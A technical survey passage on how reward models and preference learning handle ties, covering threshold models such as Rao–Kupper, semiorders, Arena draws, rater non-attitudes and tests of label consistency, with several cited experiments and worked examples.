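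Davidson's model can also reproduce the three labels. A tie is more likely than a win for the better response when d is less than 2 ln(2ν). Setting 2ν to e^15 and the difference between neighbours to 20 again gives each label a probability of about 0.993. The Rao–Kupper form is easier to extend to graded labels. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, it is an ordered logit, the standard regression model for ordered categories, with two cut points at −α and α.

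Describing the labels better does not by itself give a better reward for training, because reinforcement learning uses the rewards and ignores α. With rewards of 20, 10 and 0 and the settings of the last section (equal starting probabilities and β = 3), the trained model would favor a over b by about ten trillion to 1, though the rater is indifferent between them. Dividing the rewards by α reduces the ratio to about 7 to 1. This ratio is still arbitrary, since the labels show only that a leads b by between zero and one threshold.

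*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Rao–Kupper strengths to compute a reward. It runs tournaments among a language model's arguments on moral questions, estimates each argument's strength, and subtracts a length penalty to get the reward. The tie parameter affects the reward only through these estimates. A prior pulls all strengths towards a neutral value, because otherwise the estimate for an argument that never lost would be infinite.

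### Half labels reduce noise but not misfit

Developers can also keep the Bradley–Terry loss and label each tie 0.5. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) justifies this on the single assumption that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80%, for example, 60% wins and 40% ties give the required average of 0.8. The variance of a single label is then 0.06, compared with 0.16 when every rater must choose one response.

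With few labels, the lower variance helps. With unlimited labels, scoring ties as halves and settling them by coin toss lead to the same fit, so the three-response example still ends at 68% and 82%. In experiments with binary, three-level, five-level and exact probability labels, Liu, Pan and colleagues found that finer labels gave more accurate reward models, and that a moderate share of ties improved training when the total number of samples stayed the same. Both results are consistent with a reduction in noise.

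### Ties in direct preference optimization

Several experiments with tie models use direct preference optimization, which relies on the last section's formula for the ideal result of penalised training. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x) = (1/β) log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + constant

where π₀(x) is the probability of response x before training and π(x) its current probability. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in reward differences. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the language model's own probabilities, and putting it into the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss gives a version with ties.

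Chen and colleagues tested both versions in 2024 on translation and summarisation. For each Chinese sentence, they sampled 32 English translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. They treated the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They did the same for French on a smaller scale. For summaries of online posts, they first trained a model in the ordinary way, then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference for each prompt as tied.

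Adding the tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimization, with the slightly better response labeled as the winner, lowered performance on all three tasks. The versions that model ties avoided this drop. They performed about as well as ordinary training on clear pairs alone, and their main advantage was that they stayed closer to the starting model.

The improvement in recognising ties was larger on held-out translations. The next table shows results at the weakest penalty the researchers tried, using the Rao–Kupper rule to classify each pair as a win or a tie.

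| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Spread of reward differences on tied pairs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary, with tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, with tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

Much of the gain in recognising ties came from including them in training. The Rao–Kupper loss added nearly ten points and greatly reduced the spread. Ordinary training on clear pairs often made the model almost certain which of two nearly equal translations was better.

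In *TODO*, named after their method, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a Rao–Kupper loss with α fixed at 0.5. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and varied the share of ties from 0 to 30%. Responses with equal scores counted as ties. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the Mistral models trained with this loss scored 6.74 without ties and 6.24 with 30% ties, while those trained with the ordinary loss scored 6.46 and 6.14. The advantage was greatest without ties, when the two losses differ only by a margin of 0.5. Llama 3 did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91.

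At α = 0.5, the model gives a tie between two equally good responses a probability of only 24%, and a win for each 38%, so a tie is never the outcome it rates most likely. Its tie loss also has nearly the same slope as the loss from one ordinary win for each response (0.44 against 0.46 at a gap of 1), so the experiment provides little evidence about what a sizeable threshold adds. The comparison also favours the new method, because ordinary training had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared a tie model with the simpler method of giving ties a half label.

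The UltraFeedback ties come from equal automatic scores. Equality is transitive, so these ties form a weak order and never show the pattern a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c, which a rater with a threshold can produce. To test human ties, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on votes from the Arena website, using two training sets, one with 17% ties and the other with none.

| Method | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties | MT Bench without ties | MT Bench with ties |
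|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimization | 77.47% | 76.33% | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| With Rao–Kupper loss | 76.80% | 78.47% | 5.52 | 5.83 |

Including ties raised the accuracy of the threshold method and lowered that of ordinary training, as expected. But the threshold method with ties was only one percentage point more accurate than ordinary training without them. With 1,500 test pairs, as in the main experiment, that is a difference of 15 pairs, which is about the size of the sampling error. On MT Bench, both methods improved with ties.

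*Reward Lightning* (2026) also trained a reward model for video on annotators' choices between "A", "B" and "tie", with a tie parameter of 5. If this is e^α in the Rao–Kupper formula, two videos with equal rewards have a two-thirds chance of a tie. The paper reports that training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss often produces sizeable reward differences between tied videos, while the loss with ties keeps those differences near zero.

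### Learning thresholds from graded labels

A scale with several grades needs several thresholds. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as intervals of the reward difference. Suppose the thresholds for these grades are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with their negatives for the opposite preferences. If x's reward exceeds y's by 2, the probability that the rater calls x at least slightly better is σ(2 − 0.5), or 82%. For at least "better" it is σ(2 − 1.5), or 62%, and for "much better" it is σ(2 − 3), or 27%. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of each grade. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 correspond to the middle label, zero. With only one grade on each side, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

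Training learns the thresholds together with the rewards, and the loss can keep falling as both grow. In the three-response example, doubling the rewards and α raises the probability of each label from 0.993 to 0.99995, and doubling them again raises it further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever some set of rewards and thresholds puts every training pair in its correct interval. The loss then approaches zero as the scale grows, but no finite rewards and thresholds minimize it. They therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best.

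Their claim that the penalty guarantees a finite solution is false if every response has its own reward. A response like T in the earlier example, which beats every other response by the highest grade, would still have an unlimited reward, because nothing lies above the top threshold. The rewards did settle in their experiments, perhaps because a network shares features between responses and training stops after a set time.

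The experiments used two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). They compared three threshold methods with three simpler ones. Among the threshold methods, the symmetric version uses the same thresholds in both directions, and the asymmetric version learns each one separately. The third, the all-threshold loss, sums one Bradley–Terry loss per threshold, so getting a label wrong by several grades increases the loss more. The simpler methods were the margin and scaled losses described earlier and soft labels, which assign each grade a probability such as 0.95 or 0.65. The table averages the overall scores across the six combinations of dataset and model.

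| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best score, out of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Margin loss | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

Symmetric thresholds did best on average, beating the best simpler method by one or two points, but lost in five settings. The other two threshold methods did no better than margins, so learning thresholds does not guarantee an improvement. All runs used the same random seed, so the effect of chance is unknown.

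Afsharrad and colleagues also compared symmetric thresholds with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, using HelpSteer2 and a Llama model. With thresholds, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282. The average reward gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.8 to 0.5, partly because the penalty keeps all the rewards small.

The symmetric model had a clearer advantage at predicting the grade itself. On 448 test pairs with seven possible grades, it chose the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. The best model trained with a simpler loss, then frozen and fitted with thresholds, reached 16.1% and 48.7%. The rewards therefore have to adapt to the thresholds during training.

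Learned thresholds can also correct for differences in how people use a scale. When the researchers shifted every training label by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. But one set of thresholds can't fit two groups of annotators who use the scale differently in the same dataset, as the annotators from HelpSteer3's two vendors may have done.

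The innermost thresholds mark the reward difference at which the averaged label changes from zero to a slight preference. HelpSteer's zero labels come from disagreement between raters, so the middle interval does not measure any one rater's just noticeable difference.

### Margins without ties

The margin loss, −log σ(d − m), has the same form as the Rao–Kupper loss for a win, with m in place of α. Chen and colleagues note that direct preference optimization with a fixed margin matches their Rao–Kupper version on clear pairs. But if a developer uses a margin and discards the ties, nothing in the loss keeps the rewards of tied responses close together, as a full threshold model would.

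Adding a margin to the loss can make the estimated reward differences too large. Suppose a rater follows the Rao–Kupper model with α = ln 3, the true reward difference is 1, and the developer drops the ties. As the last section showed, a plain Bradley–Terry fit estimates the difference as 1.47. Adding a margin equal to the rater's true threshold raises the estimate to 2.35. The correct loss would divide the probability of a win by the probability that the pair is not tied, but the margin loss omits this step.

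Margins that vary between pairs can reflect how strong each preference is, but people are inconsistent when they grade that strength numerically. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then r(A) − r(B) should exceed r(C) − r(D), and the second difference becomes the margin for the first pair. Scott and Suppes studied data of this form. Such comparisons can answer questions about the relative sizes of gaps that a semiorder leaves open, such as whether Q is closer to P or to R.

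In the first experiments, the researchers derived the comparisons from language models' scores in UltraFeedback and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One way of choosing the comparisons raised test accuracy about 8 percentage points above the best alternative. The alternatives included training with the actual score differences as margins. The gain came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell. Choosing the comparisons at random gave lower accuracy but reward gaps that matched the score differences better. In both cases the researchers had to cap the margins, because uncapped margins could grow until training became unstable.

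*ResponseRank* treats a quick answer, or agreement between raters, as a sign of a strong preference, so raters don't have to report strength themselves. It compares these signals only within groups, such as one rater's labels, because some people answer faster than others. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the plain Bradley–Terry loss with 61% to 83% of the data. Its loss favours scoring every recorded winner above the loser, so it treats a slow answer as a small preference, never as indifference.

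### A test with several correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a Ties subset of 102 prompts with several equally valid answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. The score combines two conditions: every correct answer should have a higher reward than every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the gap between the highest-rewarded and lowest-rewarded correct answers.

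Suppose red, green and violet have rewards of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1. If brown has 0.5, the model meets both conditions, because the gap between violet and brown is 1.6 and the correct answers differ by at most 0.9. If brown has 1.5, the ranking is still right, but the model fails the second condition because the gap is only 0.6. The second condition holds exactly when some threshold makes all the correct answers tie but still lets each one beat every incorrect answer. When brown has 0.5, any threshold from 0.9 up to 1.6 works. The test lets this threshold differ between prompts.

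A model can do well on Ties without a tie-aware loss. In the 2025 results, a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3. The best score in the main comparison was 90.6, from a language model used as a judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall average on the benchmark, scored 81.2 on Ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7, but newer models have since replaced both.

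Training data made a large difference. Bradley–Terry models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties when trained on one dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. Giving all the correct answers equal rewards would satisfy the test, so it measures whether a model avoids arbitrary preferences. It does not test intransitive indifference, which equal rewards cannot represent.

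### When responses need thresholds of their own

All the methods so far use the same thresholds for every response, so without noise they describe semiorders. Suppose a, b and c are short answers to a technical question, and d is a long technical answer. A rater prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, but ties d with all three, which is the 3+1 pattern. If the developer compares all pairs equally often and counts ties as half a win, a has 2.5 wins, b and d have 1.5 each, and c has 0.5. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives b and d the same reward and predicts that a beats each 78% of the time.

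Adding one threshold doesn't solve the problem. The best Rao–Kupper fit also gives b and d the same score, so it must make the same prediction for a against b as for a against d. But the rater always picks a over b and always calls a and d a tie, so the fit gives a win for a and a tie probabilities close to one half each. The same is true of b against c and d against c. Neither more labels nor a freely learned α changes this.

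The intervals given earlier for a 3+1 describe this rater, with d as the wide one. For a reward model, we can write each interval as a location and a half-width, so that one response beats another when its lead in location exceeds the sum of their half-widths. Then a, b and c have locations 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5 and half-widths of 0.5, while d has location 2.5 and half-width 2. Response a leads both b and d by 2, which is enough to beat b, where it needs more than 1, but not d, where it needs more than 2.5. Replacing α in the Rao–Kupper loss with the sum of two learned half-widths would turn this into a trainable model. Multiplying these locations and half-widths by 10 gives every label a probability of at least 0.993.

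Some reward models already have a second output for each response. Distributional preference learning, introduced by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, can predict a variance as well as a mean. The probability that one response beats another then depends on the difference in their means divided by their combined spread. A wide distribution for d would bring its win rates against a, b and c closer to one half, much as a wide interval produces ties. But these models have no tie outcome, and a rate near one half could equally mean that raters have strong and opposite preferences, which is the kind of disagreement the method was designed to detect.

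Half-widths add, whereas the standard deviations of independent rewards combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This can produce relations that are not even interval orders. Suppose two responses have normally distributed rewards with means of 0.5 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 1, and two more have means of 0.1 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1. The better response wins 76% of the time in the first pair and 92% in the second, but no response beats one from the other pair more than 73% of the time. If a preference means winning more than 75% of the time, the four responses form a 2+2. The analogy is exact only when each distribution has a lowest and a highest possible reward and a preference means certain victory, since x then beats y exactly when x's whole range lies above y's.

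Distributional models also have no clear advantage on the Ties subset so far. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which uses quantile regression to predict a distribution of rewards, scored 83.2, while the larger Bradley–Terry model based on Llama scored 88.3.

Separate widths also have a limit, because the difficulty of a comparison can depend on the pair of responses. Suppose the developer adds a copy of d with an obvious mistake. The rater prefers d to the copy but still can't rank either against a, b or c. Then a ≻ b and d ≻ copy form a 2+2, which no choice of locations and widths can represent. A width describes how hard a response is to judge in general, but this rater has difficulty only when comparing a long answer with a short one.

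## What a tie label can mean

Raters can record the same tie label for different reasons. A threshold model treats a tie as a sign that two responses are close in utility, but the rater at the end of the last section called ties because a long technical answer and a short one were hard to compare at all. Two responses can also be exactly equal in value, as when both correctly name the capital of France. Or the rater may have no settled opinion about them, or may not have read them carefully.

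One tie cannot show which explanation is right, but further labels can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a rater calls responses a and b a tie. The developer can ask the rater to compare them again a few days later. The developer can also write a better version of a, check that the rater prefers it to the original, and ask the rater to compare it with b. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation, ignoring occasional slips by careful raters.

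| Why a and b tied | Same pair, judged again | Improved a against b |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Tie | Improved a wins |
| Difference within a threshold | Tie | Tie or win after one improvement, win after two |
| Incomparable | Tie | The tie can survive several improvements to either response |
| No settled opinion | Answer varies | Answer varies |
| Inattention | Answer varies, or is always a tie | The rater may not notice the improvement |

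### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have long tested whether two options are equally good by imagining a slight improvement to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument.

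Suppose that a is neither better nor worse than b, and that a⁺, an improved version of a, is still not better than b. If a and b were equal, anything better than a would also be better than b. So they are not equal, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them. Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable.

A semiorder allows the same pattern of judgements, for instance when a, b and a⁺ have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and the threshold is 1. The argument's claim that a and b are not equal is correct here, but they are still comparable, since b is better by 0.6. The first premise, that a is neither better nor worse than b, is the weak point, because a tie label shows only that the rater has no preference between them.

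According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luce presented a version of the argument for preferences in 1958, two years after introducing semiorders, and attributed it to Howard Raiffa.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, lists four other explanations for apparent incomparability. One of the usual relations may hold, but it may be hard to know which. The comparison may be possible only in imprecise units. The options may be "on a par", a fourth relation that Chang defends. Or it may be indeterminate how they compare, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone with thinning hair is bald. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the small-improvement argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Preference labels cannot settle the dispute, because a rater could label the same pairs as ties whichever view is correct.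 The labels can show whether one scale with one threshold is enough to explain the ties.

### Larger improvements

A rater may prefer a⁺ to a, and a further improvement, a⁺⁺, to a⁺, but still call b a tie with all three. These labels form a 3+1 pattern, which a constant threshold cannot produce.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou discusses a related "huge-improvement argument", which seems to make a stronger case for incomparability than the small-improvement argument. In a semiorder, an improvement of two noticeable steps is enough to count as huge. Andreou thinks this argument can be answered too, and suggests that any incomparability would arise because one of the options is itself hard to classify as positive, negative or fairly neutral. An interval order explains a 3+1 similarly, by giving b a wide interval because b itself is hard to judge.

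To rule out that explanation, the developer has to improve both responses. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a worrying blood test and gets one answer that is precise but cold and another that is warm but vague. The developer adds a missing figure to the precise answer and cuts a clumsy sentence from the warm one. The rater prefers each revised answer to its original, but calls both versions of the precise answer a tie with both versions of the warm one. This pattern is a 2+2, which intervals of any width cannot represent.

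A 2+2 can occur even when all four answers lie on a common scale. Suppose improvement raises the precise answer's utility from 0 to 0.3 and the warm answer's from 0.1 to 0.4. The rater notices any difference above 0.2 between similar answers, but only differences above 1 between answers of different kinds. The rater then gives the same 2+2 labels, although one ranking covers all four answers.

The developer could test for such a hidden ranking by giving the rater more time and a doctor's comments on each answer. If the rater still calls the same ties, a hidden ranking becomes less plausible. The developer can also ask about one quality at a time. Chang stresses that options are comparable or incomparable only with respect to some consideration, so two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value. If a rater can easily rank the answers for precision and for warmth,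 but not overall, the tie probably comes from a conflict between the two qualities.

### Indifference and conflict

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal model of such conflicts. It adds up the evidence for each option separately. If the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, the person has little reason to prefer either option and is indifferent. The paper's example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the sum is above the threshold but the difference between the totals is small relative to the sum, the person is in conflict, as in a choice between their mother and 1,000 strangers.

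Suppose a rater is indifferent when the two answers' advantages add up to less than 0.05, and in conflict when the advantages differ by less than 20% of their sum. In one pair, the first answer has an advantage of 0.31 for precision and the second has an advantage of 0.30 for warmth. The sum is 0.61 and the difference is 0.01, so the rater is in conflict. In another pair, the answers are almost identical, and one has an advantage of 0.01 while the other has none. The sum and the difference are both 0.01, so the rater is indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts the same win rate for both pairs.

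Improving one answer distinguishes the two cases. If the developer adds 0.06 to the better of the two almost identical answers, the sum rises to 0.07 and that answer wins. If the developer adds 0.06 to the precise answer, its lead over the warm one is 0.07, which is still below 20% of the new sum of 0.67, so the conflict remains. The conflict also remains if the developer improves the warm answer, or both answers, by 0.06, although the rater prefers each improved answer to its original. The model can therefore produce a 2+2.

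Flanigan and Si also examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice hard, in 18 of the 20. Eight participants showed these signs in at least two of their decisions. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Choices between chatbot answers are rarely this painful, so conflict may be much less common there.

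In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even with a single option for both indifference and conflict. But a developer who wants to know which of the two caused a tie would need to offer them as separate answers.

### Draws between chatbots

On easy questions, raters may choose a tie because the two answers are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets covering text, search and images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems such as Elo, which originated in chess, treat a draw as evidence of equal skill and move the two models' ratings closer together.

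When the researchers stopped updating the ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later results 1–3% better in relative terms, even though those results still included draws. With Elo ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

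The researchers then had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions from 3,000 votes. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings barely mattered. Draws were less likely only in the most mismatched tenth of pairings, by 4–11%.

Draws on easy questions can distort ratings. Suppose half of all questions are so easy that both models always answer correctly. On the rest, model A is right 90% of the time and model B 50%, independently of each other. Voters prefer a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise call a draw. Then A wins 22.5% of all votes, B wins 2.5%, and 75% are draws. Without the draws, A wins 90% of the votes. With each draw counted as half a win, A's score is only 60%, and adding more easy questions would bring it closer to 50%.

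A draw does not necessarily mean that two models are equally skilled, but this does not count against thresholds. Skill is a property of a model across many questions, whereas a threshold applies to the difference between two particular responses. Two correct answers to an easy question are close in utility however much the models that wrote them differ in skill, so a rater with a threshold should call a tie. A reward model scores the responses themselves, so it is correct to give those two answers similar rewards.

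Closeness in skill does seem to matter when votes are averaged. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that voters tended to call ties less often between pairs of Arena models whose decisive votes were more lopsided (correlation −0.575). The two findings are compatible because the correlation compares averages over many votes, which smooths out differences between questions. In a single vote, the question may matter much more than the models' average skill.

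### Always choosing "A"

Forced choice has no tie label, but presenting each pair in both orders can still reveal indifference. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B", then swapped the order and asked again. When a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter both times. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B.

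In one example, GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. The researchers conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% choice rate. In their tests, averaging also produced utilities that predicted new choices much better.

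A bias towards the first option could also produce the better fit, so the fit does not show that the models are indifferent in any deeper sense. Suppose a model adds a bonus of b to the utility of whichever option comes first and then picks the higher total. If the true difference in utility is larger than b, the model picks the same outcome in both orders. If it is smaller, the model picks whichever option comes first. Its answers over the two orders therefore form a semiorder with threshold b, as they would if the cause were indifference. The same would be true of a human rater with this bias, and a developer who never swaps the order would mistake the bias for a real preference.

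*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had compared. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, it rated some countries above others.

The researchers conclude that the apparent ranking came largely from the question format. But they had averaged over both orders of the options, so a habit of choosing the first one would have cancelled out. Differences in utility below a threshold could explain both results, and so could training that teaches the model to treat all lives as equal whenever the format allows it.

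### Unsettled opinions and disagreement

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. The paper calls such answers non-attitudes and distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

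Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion.

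These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' view that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. People who score inconsistently may also still compare consistently. Someone who doesn't know what number a greeting deserves could still call two greetings equal every time, and those ties would be correct.

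Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as a simpler explanation, because the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. They also found that the inconsistency does not average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than less consistent ones, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

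A rater with no opinion may call a tie, or may pick a response more or less at random. If the developer counts the tie as half a win for each response, training pulls the two rewards together even though the rater has given no evidence that the responses are close. A separate "can't judge" answer would let the developer leave out those cases without also discarding real ties.

Pooled labels add another ambiguity, because an average of one half can come from four ties or from two votes for each side. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces annotator disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, verbosity played a part in 38% of cases for MultiPref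 and 44% for HelpSteer2, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth for each. Each annotator may have had a clear preference in many of these cases, so an even split between them is poor evidence of a threshold.

Reward models don't separate agreed ties from agreed wins very well either. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on majority labels from MultiPref and measured the win probability it gave to the response it scored higher. The average was 79% for pairs with an agreed winner and 66% for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every annotator's label instead lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. The measure can't fall below 50%, so even small random differences in reward raise it above that, but 66% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.66 between responses that most annotators considered equal.

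## Testing whether labels form a semiorder

A complete set of labels can rule out a constant threshold, but a single tie cannot show whether a rater has a threshold at all. If the threshold is constant, strict preference is transitive and the labels contain no 2+2 or 3+1. Few preference datasets are complete enough for this check. Most published consistency tests require a weak order, which is a stricter condition, so a rater with a constant threshold can fail them.

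### What the data must contain

A test needs at least four responses to the same prompt, because both forbidden patterns involve four items. With three responses, we can only check whether strict preference is transitive. The rater should also label every pair, which takes six labels for four responses and 15 for six, because a missing label can hide a violation. Suppose a 3+1 has the chain a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rater never compared a with the fourth item, w. The other five labels are then consistent with a threshold, because a might have beaten w.

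The rater must be able to call a tie, because forced choice does not permit indifference (Regenwetter, 2010). If three responses all lie within the threshold and the rater tosses a coin to choose between each pair, the choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though none of them expresses a strict preference. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of language models with the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when forced choices contain no cycles and 0 when they contain as many as possible. For five responses inside one threshold, coin tosses would give an average of only 0.5.

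All the labels should come from one person. If one rater supplies a ≻ b and b ≻ c and another supplies c ≻ a, the pooled labels form a cycle, even if neither rater's own preferences do. Pooling can also produce an ordering that the separate sets of labels lack. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of comparisons among seven moral principles. Of the 60 sets of choice rates, 36 fitted a single ranking in which the higher item wins at least half the time, and 13 fitted a mixture of several rankings. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both descriptions. One of the four was Gemini, which had not fitted a mixture in any individual set.

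Raters need to label each pair more than once because they make mistakes. If a rater has a constant threshold but gives a wrong label 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance of at least one wrong label in ten pairs, and one can be enough to create a forbidden pattern. If the rater labels each pair three times, the chance that at least one pair lacks a correct majority is about 7%. Repeats also expose labels that are orderly but arbitrary. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that invents a random ranking on every run, which never contradicts itself within a run but gives unrelated rankings across runs. In their tests on homelessness services and emergency triage, a Llama model had the fewest cycles within a run, while a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings across runs.

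A public dataset from psychology, described below, meets all these requirements, but its items are gambles. None of the human preference datasets discussed earlier does. HelpSteer's raters cannot declare ties. An Arena vote covers only one pair of responses to the visitor's own prompt. PRISM contains repeated judgements, but they are numerical ratings, which always rank items transitively. MultiPref allows ties, but its four labels per pair come from different people, so they cannot serve as repeats. The small study of assistants' memory allowed ties and had the same people repeat comparisons, but only on separate pairs, not across sets of four or more responses.

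### How easily random labels pass

Three responses form three pairs, and each pair can have three labels (a win for either side or a tie), which gives 27 patterns. Thirteen are weak orders: six strict rankings, six with a tie at the top or bottom, and one three-way tie. Six more have two ties and one win. These show intransitive indifference but are still semiorders. The remaining eight violate the transitivity of strict preference. Two are cycles, and in the other six a ≻ b and b ≻ c but a ties with c.

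With four responses there are 729 patterns, of which 219 have transitive strict preference. A 2+2 can occur in 12 ways and a 3+1 in 24, depending on which response is in which position. Removing the 2+2 patterns leaves 207 interval orders, and also removing the 3+1 patterns leaves 183 semiorders. The table extends the count to six responses.

| Responses | All patterns | Strict preference transitive | Interval orders | Semiorders | Weak orders |
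|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| 4 | 729 | 219 | 207 | 183 | 75 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 4,231 | 3,451 | 2,371 | 541 |
| 6 | 14,348,907 | 130,023 | 81,663 | 38,703 | 4,683 |

A rater who picks one of the three labels at random for each pair produces a semiorder 70% of the time with three responses, 25% with four, 4% with five and 0.3% with six. A semiorder on one prompt with four responses is weak evidence against random labelling, but a rater whose labels form a semiorder on each of ten such prompts is almost certainly not labelling at random.

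Most of the test's power comes from checking that strict preference is transitive, which many models without a threshold also imply. Of the 219 transitive patterns on four responses, 84% are semiorders. The share falls to 56% with five responses and 30% with six, so larger sets of responses test the threshold itself much better.

The pass rates also depend on how often the rater calls ties. A rater who calls a tie 80% of the time and otherwise picks a winner at random passes on 95% of trios, and one who always calls a tie passes on all of them. The pass rate after shuffling the rater's own labels among the pairs is a fairer benchmark, because shuffling keeps the number of ties the same.

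Intransitive indifference would be evidence for a threshold if it recurred when the rater judged the same responses again, with few violations of strict transitivity. Passing the semiorder test is not itself evidence for a threshold, because every weak order passes.

### Language models as judges

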